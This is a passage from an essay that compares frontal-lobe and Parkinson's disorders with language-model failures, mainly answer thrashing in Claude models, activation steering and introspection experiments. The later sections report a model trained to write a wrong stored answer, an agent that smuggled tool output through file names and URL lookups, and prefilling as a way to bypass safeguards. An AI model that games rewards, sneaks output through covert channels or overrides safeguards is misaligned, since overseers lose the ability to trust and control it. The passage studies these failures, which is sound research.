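Later studies add to the evidence against the agonists. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found rates in Luxembourg similar to those in the earlier research, 15.4 per cent with the drugs and 6.9 per cent without, and the disorders became more common among users over two years. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose. NEJM Clinician reports that in a French study that interviewed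 patients every year, about half of the agonist users who had no such disorder at the start later developed one.

### A failed brake or a changed value

These patients may gamble because they want to, rather than because they have lost their self-control, as people with frontal damage may have when they behave in socially improper ways. Dopamine also helps the brain register unexpected reward, so a drug that imitates it could make a bet or a purchase seem more worthwhile than it used to, while leaving the patient's ability to stop an action intact.

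The toy competition shows how different these faults are. The doctor has again asked the patient to pass the tea, and each row changes one thing.

| What changes | Drinking | Passing | Product of the two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal of passing has no influence | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The urge to drink is much stronger, and the goal of passing is intact | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| The patient's goal becomes drinking | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

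The patient drinks the tea in all three cases. The middle row resembles a compulsion. Its product, on which Botvinick and colleagues base their measure of conflict, is high, as expected in someone struggling against an urge. In the bottom row, the 0.6 units of bias that supported passing now support drinking. A monitor would have no conflict to detect, and strengthening the patient's control over his actions would make him more likely to drink. The same would be true of a language model trained on the wrong rewards.

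A real patient's goals are unlikely to change this completely. Someone who starts to gamble probably still wants to keep his house, so some conflict should remain. Still, the example may help explain why doctors miss these disorders. The neurologist Howard Weiss, quoted in the same MDedge report, says patients tend to deny or play down the behaviour. Some may do this because their wants have changed and they see less of a problem, though embarrassment would have the same effect.

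Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, compared impulsivity with the presence and severity of these disorders, and concluded that impulsivity makes them worse but does not cause them. This fits the idea that the drug changes what a person values and that poor self-control then lets the behaviour go further. It does not show that the value signal has changed, which would require measuring that signal.

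If the drug alters a patient's wants, those wants should shift back when the dose comes down. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in people still on them. Some people probably stopped because of their gambling or shopping, which makes the lower rates in the group that stopped more striking. But the survey did not follow anyone through a change of dose, so it can't show how fully people recover, or whether a habit that began under the drug can continue without it.

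## Frontal disinhibition and goal neglect: knowing the rule and not following it

At 35, an accountant known as EVR had a brain tumour removed. The operation damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, on both sides of his brain. EVR had been prudent and responsible. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that he then fell out of work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, and eventually had to move in with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he went through two divorces in two years. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he could take hours to decide where to eat because he discussed each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

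Eslinger and Damasio described EVR in 1985 and found that he matched or outperformed healthy people on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. They called his condition "acquired sociopathy". Behaviour like his is more often called disinhibition, the failure to hold back impulses or socially improper acts, but that describes only part of his trouble. Disinhibition could explain why someone rushes into a bad business deal, but not why he spends two hours choosing a restaurant. EVR also doesn't seem to have acquired a strong new desire, as the Parkinson's patients who start gambling may have.

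Writers often pair EVR with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar passing through the front of his head in 1848. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage "does not estimate size or money accurately" and would have refused $1,000 for a few pebbles. But the evidence about Gage is limited. A local newspaper reported at the time that he was in full possession of his reason, nobody gave him anything like EVR's tests, and researchers have had to use computers to estimate the damage to his brain. Some people also function well after such injuries. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with damage to the right frontal lobe who, nine years later, had no problems at work or at home and did about as well as healthy people on most tests.

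### Choosing without a sense of value

EVR's test scores puzzled researchers, who designed tasks that were more like real decisions. In the best known, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks make a profit in the long run and two make a loss, but keeping an exact count is too hard. Schneider and Koenigs report that healthy players gradually move to the good decks and start to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad one. People with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and do not sweat beforehand.

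Patients might prefer the bad decks because they care too much about winning or too little about losing. To find out, experimenters reversed the order, so that losses came immediately and rewards came later. A patient driven only by reward should then have avoided the bad decks. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the patients still preferred these decks, which suggests that later rewards and losses had little influence on their choices.

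Other experiments in Schneider and Koenigs' review suggest that the problem is broader than neglect of the future. In one, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Researchers use the same test, called devaluation, to detect habits in rats and in people with OCD. A strong habit or a weak goal could explain the patients' choices, but so could an out-of-date estimate of how much they wanted the food.

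Patients with this damage who prefer X to Y and Y to Z are also less likely than other people to choose X over Z consistently. Their choices don't form a consistent set of goals that the parts of the patient could serve. This differs from the incoherence of an alien hand, where one part of the patient acts against the rest.

We can adapt the toy competition over the cup of tea to EVR's evenings out. Suppose two restaurants each receive 0.4 units of activation and inhibit each other as before. Both settle at about 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5, and he chooses neither. If a sense of value added 0.4 to one of them, it would settle at 0.8 and the other at zero. Lacking that sense of value could also make him rash, because a persuasive business partner might push one option over the threshold with nothing to count against it.

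Poor gambling does not prove that the value signal is lost, because damage to the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex can also lower scores, apparently because the task requires executive functions. A study of 344 people with brain damage helps to distinguish these two causes. It linked poor gambling mainly to ventromedial damage, and poor scores on executive tests to damage to the outer surface and the anterior cingulate.

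### Breaking rules that one can state

EVR mostly harmed himself, but people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often break rules that protect others. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* reports that criminal behaviour develops in 37 to 57 per cent of people with frontotemporal dementia, 21 to 55 per cent of those with semantic dementia, a related disease in which people lose the meanings of words, and 5 to 12 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. A 2015 retrospective study by Liljegren and colleagues had already drawn attention to criminal behaviour in frontotemporal and semantic dementia.

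Doctors can confuse frontotemporal dementia with Alzheimer's disease in living patients, so Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, used 220 cases confirmed by autopsy. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports that 42 per cent of the patients with frontotemporal dementia had committed crimes, compared with 14.9 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. Among the offenders, 82 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia had offended repeatedly, compared with 53.3 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

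The types of offence also differ. Typical ones in Alzheimer's are forgetting to pay a bill or causing an accident in confusing traffic, which poor memory or a poor grasp of the situation would explain. People with frontotemporal dementia commit thefts, sexual offences and assaults as well as traffic offences. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that criminal behaviour is more common early in dementia than in the general population, but declines after diagnosis. If a general loss of intellect were responsible, criminal behaviour should become more common as the disease advances, although closer supervision by families after diagnosis may also contribute to the decline.

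Many of these patients can still say what the rules are. The review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* describes a study comparing 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the moral norms and could judge dilemmas that did not involve harming someone directly. The frontotemporal group had trouble only with rapid, emotionally driven judgements. The case report *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* notes that such patients may understand what they are doing, and sometimes admit it was wrong, but still fail to control their behaviour.

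It is less clear how much these patients still understand of the rules they can state. A patient who says that stealing is wrong may know it as well as anyone but fail to act on that knowledge. Or he may still be able to state the rule but have lost most of what used to go with it, such as unease at the thought of being caught.

Several findings favour the second possibility, at least partly. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that these patients tend to approve of harming one person to increase overall welfare, so their judgements aren't entirely normal. People with ventromedial damage give similar answers, and they also produce fewer workable ideas when asked how to handle an awkward situation, such as meeting an angry friend at a party. Answering that kind of question takes social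 knowledge that reciting a norm doesn't require.

Answers to moral dilemmas are also a poor guide to conduct. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts these dilemmas with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage chose the calculated option in the dilemmas, but in the game they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though this cost them money. The dilemmas asked what someone ought to do, as does a question about whether theft is wrong, whereas the game involved decisions about real money.

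### A race between going and stopping

The case report attributes the patients' conduct to damaged inhibitory circuits. Researchers most often measure inhibition with the stop-signal task. An arrow appears, and the participant presses a left or right key as quickly as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must try not to press. A successful stop produces no key press to time, so researchers have to infer its speed.

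Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain the standard method, which treats each trial as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the cross starts a "stop" process, and neither affects the speed of the other. If the go process finishes first, the person presses the key. If the stop process does, the hand stays still. The responses that escape are therefore the fast ones. *A Comparison of Acute Neurocognitive and Psychotomimetic Effects of a Synthetic Cannabinoid*, a drug study that used the task, sets out the calculation:

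stopping time = go time at the nth percentile − delay before the stop signal,

where n is the percentage of stop trials on which the person pressed the key anyway.

Suppose a woman's responses on ordinary trials are spread evenly between 300 and 700 milliseconds after the arrow. In another 80 trials, the cross appears 250 milliseconds after the arrow, and she fails to stop on 30 of them, or 37.5 per cent. The fastest 37.5 per cent of her ordinary responses take less than 450 milliseconds, so her stop process must finish about 450 milliseconds after the arrow. Her stopping time is therefore 450 − 250 = 200 milliseconds.

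In practice, a computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, until the person stops about half the time. Participants who guess how the delay changes may wait for the cross, which makes the estimate unreliable, so experimenters tell them not to wait.

Another problem arises if the stop process sometimes fails to start. Suppose a man has the same go times as the woman and stops equally fast when the stop process starts, but on 16 of the 80 stop trials the cross doesn't trigger it, and he presses the key. On the other 64 he fails to stop at the same rate as she does, which adds 24 presses, for a total of 40, or half the stop trials. The midpoint of his ordinary responses is 500 milliseconds, and the formula gives a stopping time of 250 milliseconds. He therefore appears to stop more slowly than the woman, although his stop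 process is as fast as hers.

Verbruggen and colleagues call these lapses "trigger failures" and suggest adding trials on which the cross and the arrow appear together. The woman should stop every time, because her stop process would finish at 200 milliseconds and her fastest response takes 300. The man would still respond on about one trial in five.

Describing a patient as disinhibited may misidentify the problem. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses the proposal that people who do badly at stopping often have normal inhibition but trouble keeping the goal in mind. The instruction to stop applies to only some trials, and a person who isn't keeping it in mind may be slow to recognise the cross as the signal to stop, or may not recognise it at all.

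### Is there a place in the brain for stopping?

In the most influential account, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the pre-supplementary motor area send a stop command through the basal ganglia, which suppresses activity in the primary motor cortex. *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* presents evidence against such a special role for the right side. Damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus can also impair stopping, and the left hemisphere can sometimes compensate when the right gyrus is damaged.

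Other researchers doubt that the right gyrus is specialised for stopping. *Attentional spatial cueing of the stop-signal* points out that it is also active when people turn their attention to something unexpected that matters to them. Stopping and this shift of attention are hard to separate in the stop-signal task because the cross is deliberately rare. This also weakens the case that the activity in WH's prefrontal cortex reflected an attempt to restrain his alien hand, since the hand's movements may simply have surprised him.

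Inhibition is also not a single ability. In *Dorsal Posterior Parietal Cortex Lesions Disrupt Spatial‐ but Not Motor‐Based Inhibition*, Ouerfelli‐Ethier, Jurkiewicz and colleagues found that people with damage to the upper back part of the brain were impaired on a spatial form of inhibition but performed normally on the stop-signal task. The automatic inhibition missing from SA's alien hand is different again, because it works outside awareness, whereas responding to a stop signal requires the person to understand what it means.

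### "I must raise my hand!"

The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say, "I must raise my hand!" but make no attempt to raise it. He did nothing else instead, and he had no impulse to suppress.

The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues named this goal neglect. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996) defines it as disregarding a task requirement that the person has understood and remembered, and reports that healthy people do it too. An earlier report, *The central executive component of working memory*, describes the task. Pairs of letters or numbers flash side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The participant reads aloud only the letters on one side and ignores the numbers. After the tenth of 13 pairs, a plus or minus sign appears in the middle. A plus means "watch the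 right from now on" and a minus means "watch the left".

Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 sequences. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started. They had explained the rule correctly before the block began, and papers marked PLUS and MINUS lay on the right and left of the table throughout. When asked again after the block, every participant stated the rule correctly.

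They were able to follow the rule. Seven of the 15 began to do so early in the second block, after being asked to repeat it and, in some cases, answering questions about each trial. In a group of 41 people in their sixties, the experimenter eventually pointed out each mistake, and everyone succeeded. People who had obeyed the sign once seldom failed again. In this respect, goal neglect differs from goal drift in AI agents, where an agent gradually departs from a goal it was following.

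Five of seven patients with frontal damage also failed the first block. Duncan does not report whether those patients could still state the rule, so the clearest evidence from this task that someone can know the rule without following it comes from healthy people.

People who neglect a rule can't always describe it. In Duncan, Schramm and colleagues' *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), 88 people did two tasks with five rules each. A rule counted as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of the relevant trials right, which happened in 28 per cent of cases. In 65 per cent of those cases, the person could still describe the rule afterwards. In the rest, the person may have forgotten it.

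Neglect became more common as the instructions grew longer. Extra rules increased neglect even when people knew that they would not need them in the trials ahead. That counts against the idea that people neglect a rule because they have too much to do at that moment. Duncan and colleagues think that people turn instructions into a kind of mental program before they begin, and that when the rules are complex, people leave some parts out of the program, although they still remember the words.

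This explains how a person can break a rule even though no part of them opposes it. If the patient in the toy competition had neither an effective goal nor a strong habit of drinking, he would do nothing, like Luria's patient. A conflict monitor would again have nothing to detect, which may be why an experimenter's comments help so much.

A competing rule can make it even harder for patients to follow a rule they know. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a study in which frontal patients had to predict where a blue circle would appear next. A few red circles, which followed a different rule, interrupted the series. The experimenter had told the patients to return to the blue rule afterwards, but the next blue circle also happened to fit the red rule, which could lead some of them to follow that rule instead.

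### Three patients go shopping

The letter task lasts a few seconds at a time, and an experimenter chooses when the rule applies. Shallice and Burgess wanted to see what happens when people have to organise themselves. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), they studied three people with head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests of frontal function.

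One of the new tests, the multiple errands test, took place in a London shopping street. The patients had to buy items such as a brown loaf, find out some information, and keep to rules such as spending as little as possible. The errands were easy, but nobody told the patients when to move on to the next. The patients were inefficient and broke the rules. In another test, they had to divide their time among several simple tasks at a desk. They typically spent too long on one and neglected the others.

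Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something around them prompted it. As with utilization behaviour, standard tests may have missed the problem because the examiner keeps supplying the goal. But Shallice's earlier patient turned to whatever was in front of him between tasks, while these three carried on with what they were doing.

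Duncan instead suggests that frontal patients may get the high scores because the tests used depend little on setting up new goals. He and Paul Burgess tested three frontal patients whose IQs ranged from 126 to 130 on the WAIS, a widely used test that averages many different subtests. On the Culture Fair test, which consists of new problems with shapes, they scored 87, 99 and 109, an average drop of about 30 points. Healthy people with low Culture Fair scores were also more likely to neglect the plus or minus sign, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.56 in three experiments.

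*Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* reports that an easier version of the errands test still separated patients from healthy people after allowing for IQ. That seems to count against Duncan, but the IQ scores came from a version of the WAIS, the kind of test he argues is insensitive to frontal damage. An analysis using Culture Fair scores would test his idea better.

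### Telling the three losses apart

A man with frontotemporal dementia may steal from a shop and still agree that stealing is wrong. He might have lost the ability to stop himself, he might no longer feel that the consequences matter, or the rule might not have come to mind when he saw the goods. An interview can't distinguish these explanations, because he would say the same thing in each case.

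A set of short tasks might. The predictions below assume that only one function has failed and that the patient understands the instructions.

| Task | Inhibition lost | Value signals lost | Goal maintenance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal appears together with the arrow | usually stops | stops | often presses the key |
| Stop signal appears later | stops too slowly | stops normally | often fails, but stops quickly when the process starts |
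| Unhurried choice between a food he is full of and another | chooses the other | often chooses the food he is full of | chooses the other |
| Reminder of the rule just before acting | helps little | helps little | helps a lot |

The reminder is probably the most useful of these, and the easiest to try outside a laboratory. It has to come after a delay and at the moment of action, since people with goal neglect can repeat a rule at the start of a task and then ignore it. A reminder could also give the patient another motive, because they may want to please the person who gives it. To control for this, the experimenter could compare a reminder of the rule with an equally friendly remark about something else.

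Patients will often fit more than one column. FK had trouble with both goals and inhibition, and frontotemporal dementia spreads through regions involved in all three functions. For these patients, the tasks would be more useful for measuring how much each loss contributes. If the man who steals does well on every stop trial but still takes things even when a shop assistant reminds him not to, training him to pause before he acts is unlikely to help.

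## A language model that writes an answer it has rejected

People with goal neglect can state a rule and still not follow it. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, did something similar when finding the area of a triangle. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before its reply, it worked out that the area was 24 square centimetres. It then wrote that the answer was 48, noted the mistake, and kept making it.

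Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, includes part of the transcript. "I keep writing 48 by accident," the model wrote. Later it suggested that a demon had possessed it, and said it would answer 48 "BECAUSE CLEARLY MY FINGERS ARE POSSESSED". In the reply that followed, it worked through the last step correctly and reached 24, but gave the area as 48.

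Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". Its staff found several cases in transcripts from the training of Opus 4.6, and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5. They did not see it in ordinary pilot use.

### A wrong answer that earned a reward

During part of its training, a model attempts problems. A program compares each answer with a stored one, and if they match, training makes the model more likely to write the same text in future. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems whose stored answer was wrong. The stored answer to the triangle problem was 48.

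If the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that derives 24 earns the reward only if it then answers 48. Training on this problem would therefore reinforce what the model did in the transcript, while training on many other problems would keep its arithmetic sound.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside the network for signs of a memorised answer. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a word the model is about to write. They then used an attribution graph to trace which features contributed to the answer 48. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Its description of the model's activity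 at one point in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48".

Both results come from a single transcript, and neither explains why the feature was strong enough to persist through so many corrections. But they suggest that the model wrote 48 because it recognised the problem, not because it made an arithmetic error.

The toy competition over the cup of tea can represent this case. Suppose the problem gives 48 a cue strength of 1.4 and the derivation gives 24 a strength of 1.0. If each inhibits the other as before, 48 settles at 1.2 and 24 at 0.4. Conflict is high, and a brain that worked as Botvinick and colleagues propose would respond by strengthening the goal. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it writes, so it can strengthen the goal only through what it adds to the context. The problem statement also remains in the context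 and can activate the "say 48" feature every time an answer is due. Each 48 already in the text may also make the next one more likely.

### Slips on variable names

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, estimates that thrashing occurs in about one in 10,000 training transcripts, around 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. That would make the earlier model's rate roughly one in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no items.

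Wrong stored answers explain only some of the thrashing, because the model also thrashed on other things, including variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. In an invented example, a program might call a quantity "item_total" where most similar programs call it "total". A model that has seen "total" thousands of times could keep writing it while trying to write "item_total".

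This resembles the capture error of the man who meant to drive to work but put on his gardening boots. He presumably took them off and left, whereas a thrashing model repeats the slip immediately after correcting it. For the variable names, Anthropic infers memorisation from where the slips occur, which is weaker evidence than the graph in the triangle case.

Anthropic also measured patterns of activity that represent emotions. Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, the patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and fell when it recovered. The model's angry wording alone could not establish this change in its internal activity. But these patterns are not a reliable sign of thrashing. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5 per cent of training episodes, roughly 15 times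 the estimated rate of thrashing, and many of those episodes showed no distress in the text.

### An agent that would not stop trying

Mythos Preview also made 847 attempts to use a broken tool in one transcript. Someone had asked it a simple question that required running commands on a computer, but the tool returned no output. The model tried to get the result out in other ways, for example by writing it into file names or hiding it in requests to look up web addresses. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Towards the end, it repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

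The agent kept devising new workarounds, all of which served the question it had to answer. Its goal coherence was excellent, but it lacked a good estimate of when further attempts had stopped being worthwhile. This can look like the same fault as thrashing, but the agent was not repeating an act it had rejected.

Another transcript falls between the two. Mythos Preview was asked to prove an inequality that has no proof, and it soon identified that the problem was missing information. It wrote that it was giving up but carried on, then settled for a trivial case and reworked it 56 times. As in thrashing, its actions contradicted what it had just written, but the pressure to continue probably came from the task rather than a memorised word.

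### Recovering from a push

Anthropic came across thrashing by accident, but McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced similar behaviour in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity to change what it writes. They asked five models to explain things like how to organise a closet, and boosted an unrelated feature throughout each answer. They adjusted each boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

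In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The researchers were still boosting the feature during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

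McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They count a case only if the model explicitly starts again and its last attempt scores higher than its first, so they miss any recovery that happens without comment. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8 per cent of its steered answers, and the four smaller models did it in less than 1 per cent. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

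| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The 26 features in the middle row responded differently when an answer matched its question than when the researchers had paired it with the wrong question. Switching these features off (an ablation, the artificial counterpart of a lesion) made restarts rarer, but switching off equally active random features did not. For the bottom row, the researchers instructed the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic. This made restarts four times as common but no more likely to succeed.

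Training had a similar effect. After the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on examples of answers that go wrong and then recover, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. A model can evidently learn to write "wait, that's not right" without getting better at correcting its answer. The researchers tried only one training method, though, and another might work better.

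McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a restart requires some access to the network's own disturbed activity. They took the off-topic openings of steered answers and gave them to the same model without steering, as though it had just written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in matched trials. Reading the text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, just as a person can notice a mistake by seeing their hand close around the wrong object.

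The unsteered model's corrections also succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time under steering. This may help to explain thrashing. Opus 4.6 readily noticed that it had written 48, but the pressure to write it was still there when it tried to correct itself.

The researchers ran a second control to test whether a few on-topic sentences are enough to keep a model on topic after it restarts. They took 447 recoveries and scored what the steered model wrote next. With no earlier text, it scored 8.7. After an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, it scored 30.4, and after its own correction it scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from an internal process that resists the steering, and the experiment can't distinguish between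 them.

### A word placed in the model's mouth

When Opus 4.6 wrote that its fingers were possessed, it was disowning something it had written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey studied what such statements depend on. The experiment used prefilling, in which someone else writes all or part of the model's reply and the conversation continues as though the model had written it.

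Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then added a pattern representing bread to the model's activity before the prefilled reply. To obtain the pattern, Lindsey recorded the network's activity when someone asks about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. With the pattern added, the model often accepted the word as intentional. It also explained why bread had come to mind, much as the split-brain patient explained his choice of a shovel. In one published example, the model then called its explanation strange and withdrew it.

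Adding the pattern after the prefilled word, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depends partly on its activity before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looks in the text. The comparator model proposes a similar check for movement, except that the comparison there is with a predicted sensation rather than a planned word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment.

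Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, produced the opposite error in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and write about it, then to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. It chose a food freely and correctly reported that nobody had. They then replaced its stored activity for the user's request with activity from a request to describe haggis, and the model wrongly reported that someone else had written the beginning. They could produce this false alarm in all eight topics they tried, including sports and philosophers.

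They could also hide a real prefill. In five subjects where the model normally detected one, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the stored activity to match the planted text, it fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its words with its intention only when a question about them comes up. It responds to surprise more continuously, since an unexpected word in its own text makes it less certain about what comes next. But when Asvin G. and Lindsey separated the two signals, the verdict did not depend on the surprise signal. If a thrashing model works the same way, it may not check each 48 against its intention as it writes.

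### How far to trust a disavowal

Lindsey's paper also includes an experiment with no planted words. The researcher told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, and the released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects an injected concept. A set of "gate" features promotes the answer "no" by default. Other features, called evidence carriers, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends largely on separate processes in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being able to name the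 concept.

The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from a particular kind of training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers, but not when the model only learned to imitate good ones. Gemma's detection rate may be low partly because training made it less likely to report injected thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

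A circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance may detect only that something is odd. To test this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third condition to Lindsey's original test. They left the network's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated text from an injected thought.

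That result weakens the case for introspection in the strong sense, in which a model represents its own states as such. It bears less directly on the experiment with "bread", where the planted pattern had to be present before the word and a different layer of the network was the most sensitive. Lindsey also suggests a fairly simple mechanism for that experiment, a circuit that checks how likely the word was given the activity before it. Such a circuit could help detect prefills, which people often use to bypass a model's safeguards.

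Noticing foreign text is also different from resisting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model has a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games, and prefilled text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these prefills, depending on where the text went, and never flagged its own writing as foreign. In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, it either returned to its usual preference but claimed the prefilled text as its own, or identified the text as foreign but still followed it.

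Claude Opus 4.6, the model that described its fingers as possessed, did much worse at recognising its own work. When shown transcripts of coding tasks, it denied having produced nearly all of them, including most of the successful runs it had produced. Coding transcripts are very different from a geometry problem, but when a model disowns its own work so readily, its disowning an answer is not by itself strong evidence of a conflict.

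### Where the likeness to an alien hand holds

| | Alien hand | Answer thrashing | Planted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was intended | the person's own action | 24 | some other word |
| Source of the unwanted act | the person's own brain | a response learned in training | the experimenter |
| Trigger | often a nearby object | the problem or familiar code | none |
| Does the system disown it? | usually | often | usually, unless the researcher plants the concept |

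Thrashing resembles SA's case more closely than the "bread" experiment does. SA, the woman whose right hand grasped whatever came near it, understood what she was supposed to do but could not stop the hand. While working on a training problem, Opus 4.6 had the right answer but kept writing a different one. In the "bread" experiment, which is more like having someone else move your hand, the model had not produced the word, so it was correct to disown it.

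When interviewers asked one instance of Opus 4.6 about thrashing, it described the model's computation as "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". The memorised answer may be external to the reasoning, but the same network produces both, just as a patient's own motor cortex moves an alien hand.

Despite their similarities, the patient and the language model act differently. A patient can move both hands at the same time, so she can use one to hold the other back. A language model has a single stream of output, so it must write 24 and 48 one after the other, and it has no second channel with which to restrain that stream. Everything it writes becomes part of its later input. It also has no sensations of movement to compare with a prediction.

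The talk of demons is poor evidence too. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who keep making the same mistake often joke that something has possessed them. A model could joke in the same way whatever was happening inside it. The repeated 48 and the feature behind it are much better evidence of a conflict.

Alien hand syndrome also usually follows brain damage, but nothing in Opus 4.6 was damaged. Thrashing is closer to a habit in that respect, because training had strengthened a response that the model's reasoning contradicted.

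Lindsey's experiment makes it harder to explain why a thrashing model disowns the answer it writes. In that experiment, a pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier activity led it to accept the word as its own. The "say 48" feature was also active early on, so one might expect Opus 4.6 to accept 48. Perhaps the check doesn't use that kind of activity, or Opus 4.6 differs from the models Lindsey tested. The written derivation may instead have outweighed the feature. The triangle transcript contained a calculation that led to 24, whereas nothing in the bread conversations argued for a different word. This would fit Wolpe and colleagues' theory that a movement feels alien when it conflicts with an intention that is still intact. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting the derivation, leaving only the problem and the answer, and asking the model whether it meant to write 48. If the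 derivation makes the model disown 48, the model should now accept that answer and explain why it is right.

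## AI agents that follow their surroundings and lose their goal

Answer thrashing is rare. Language-model agents much more often use a tool because it is available, which looks like utilization behaviour. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) named this tool overuse in *SMART*, and counted a call as needless if the model could answer the same question correctly without tools. Two small open models made needless calls on more than 30 per cent of a set of school maths problems.

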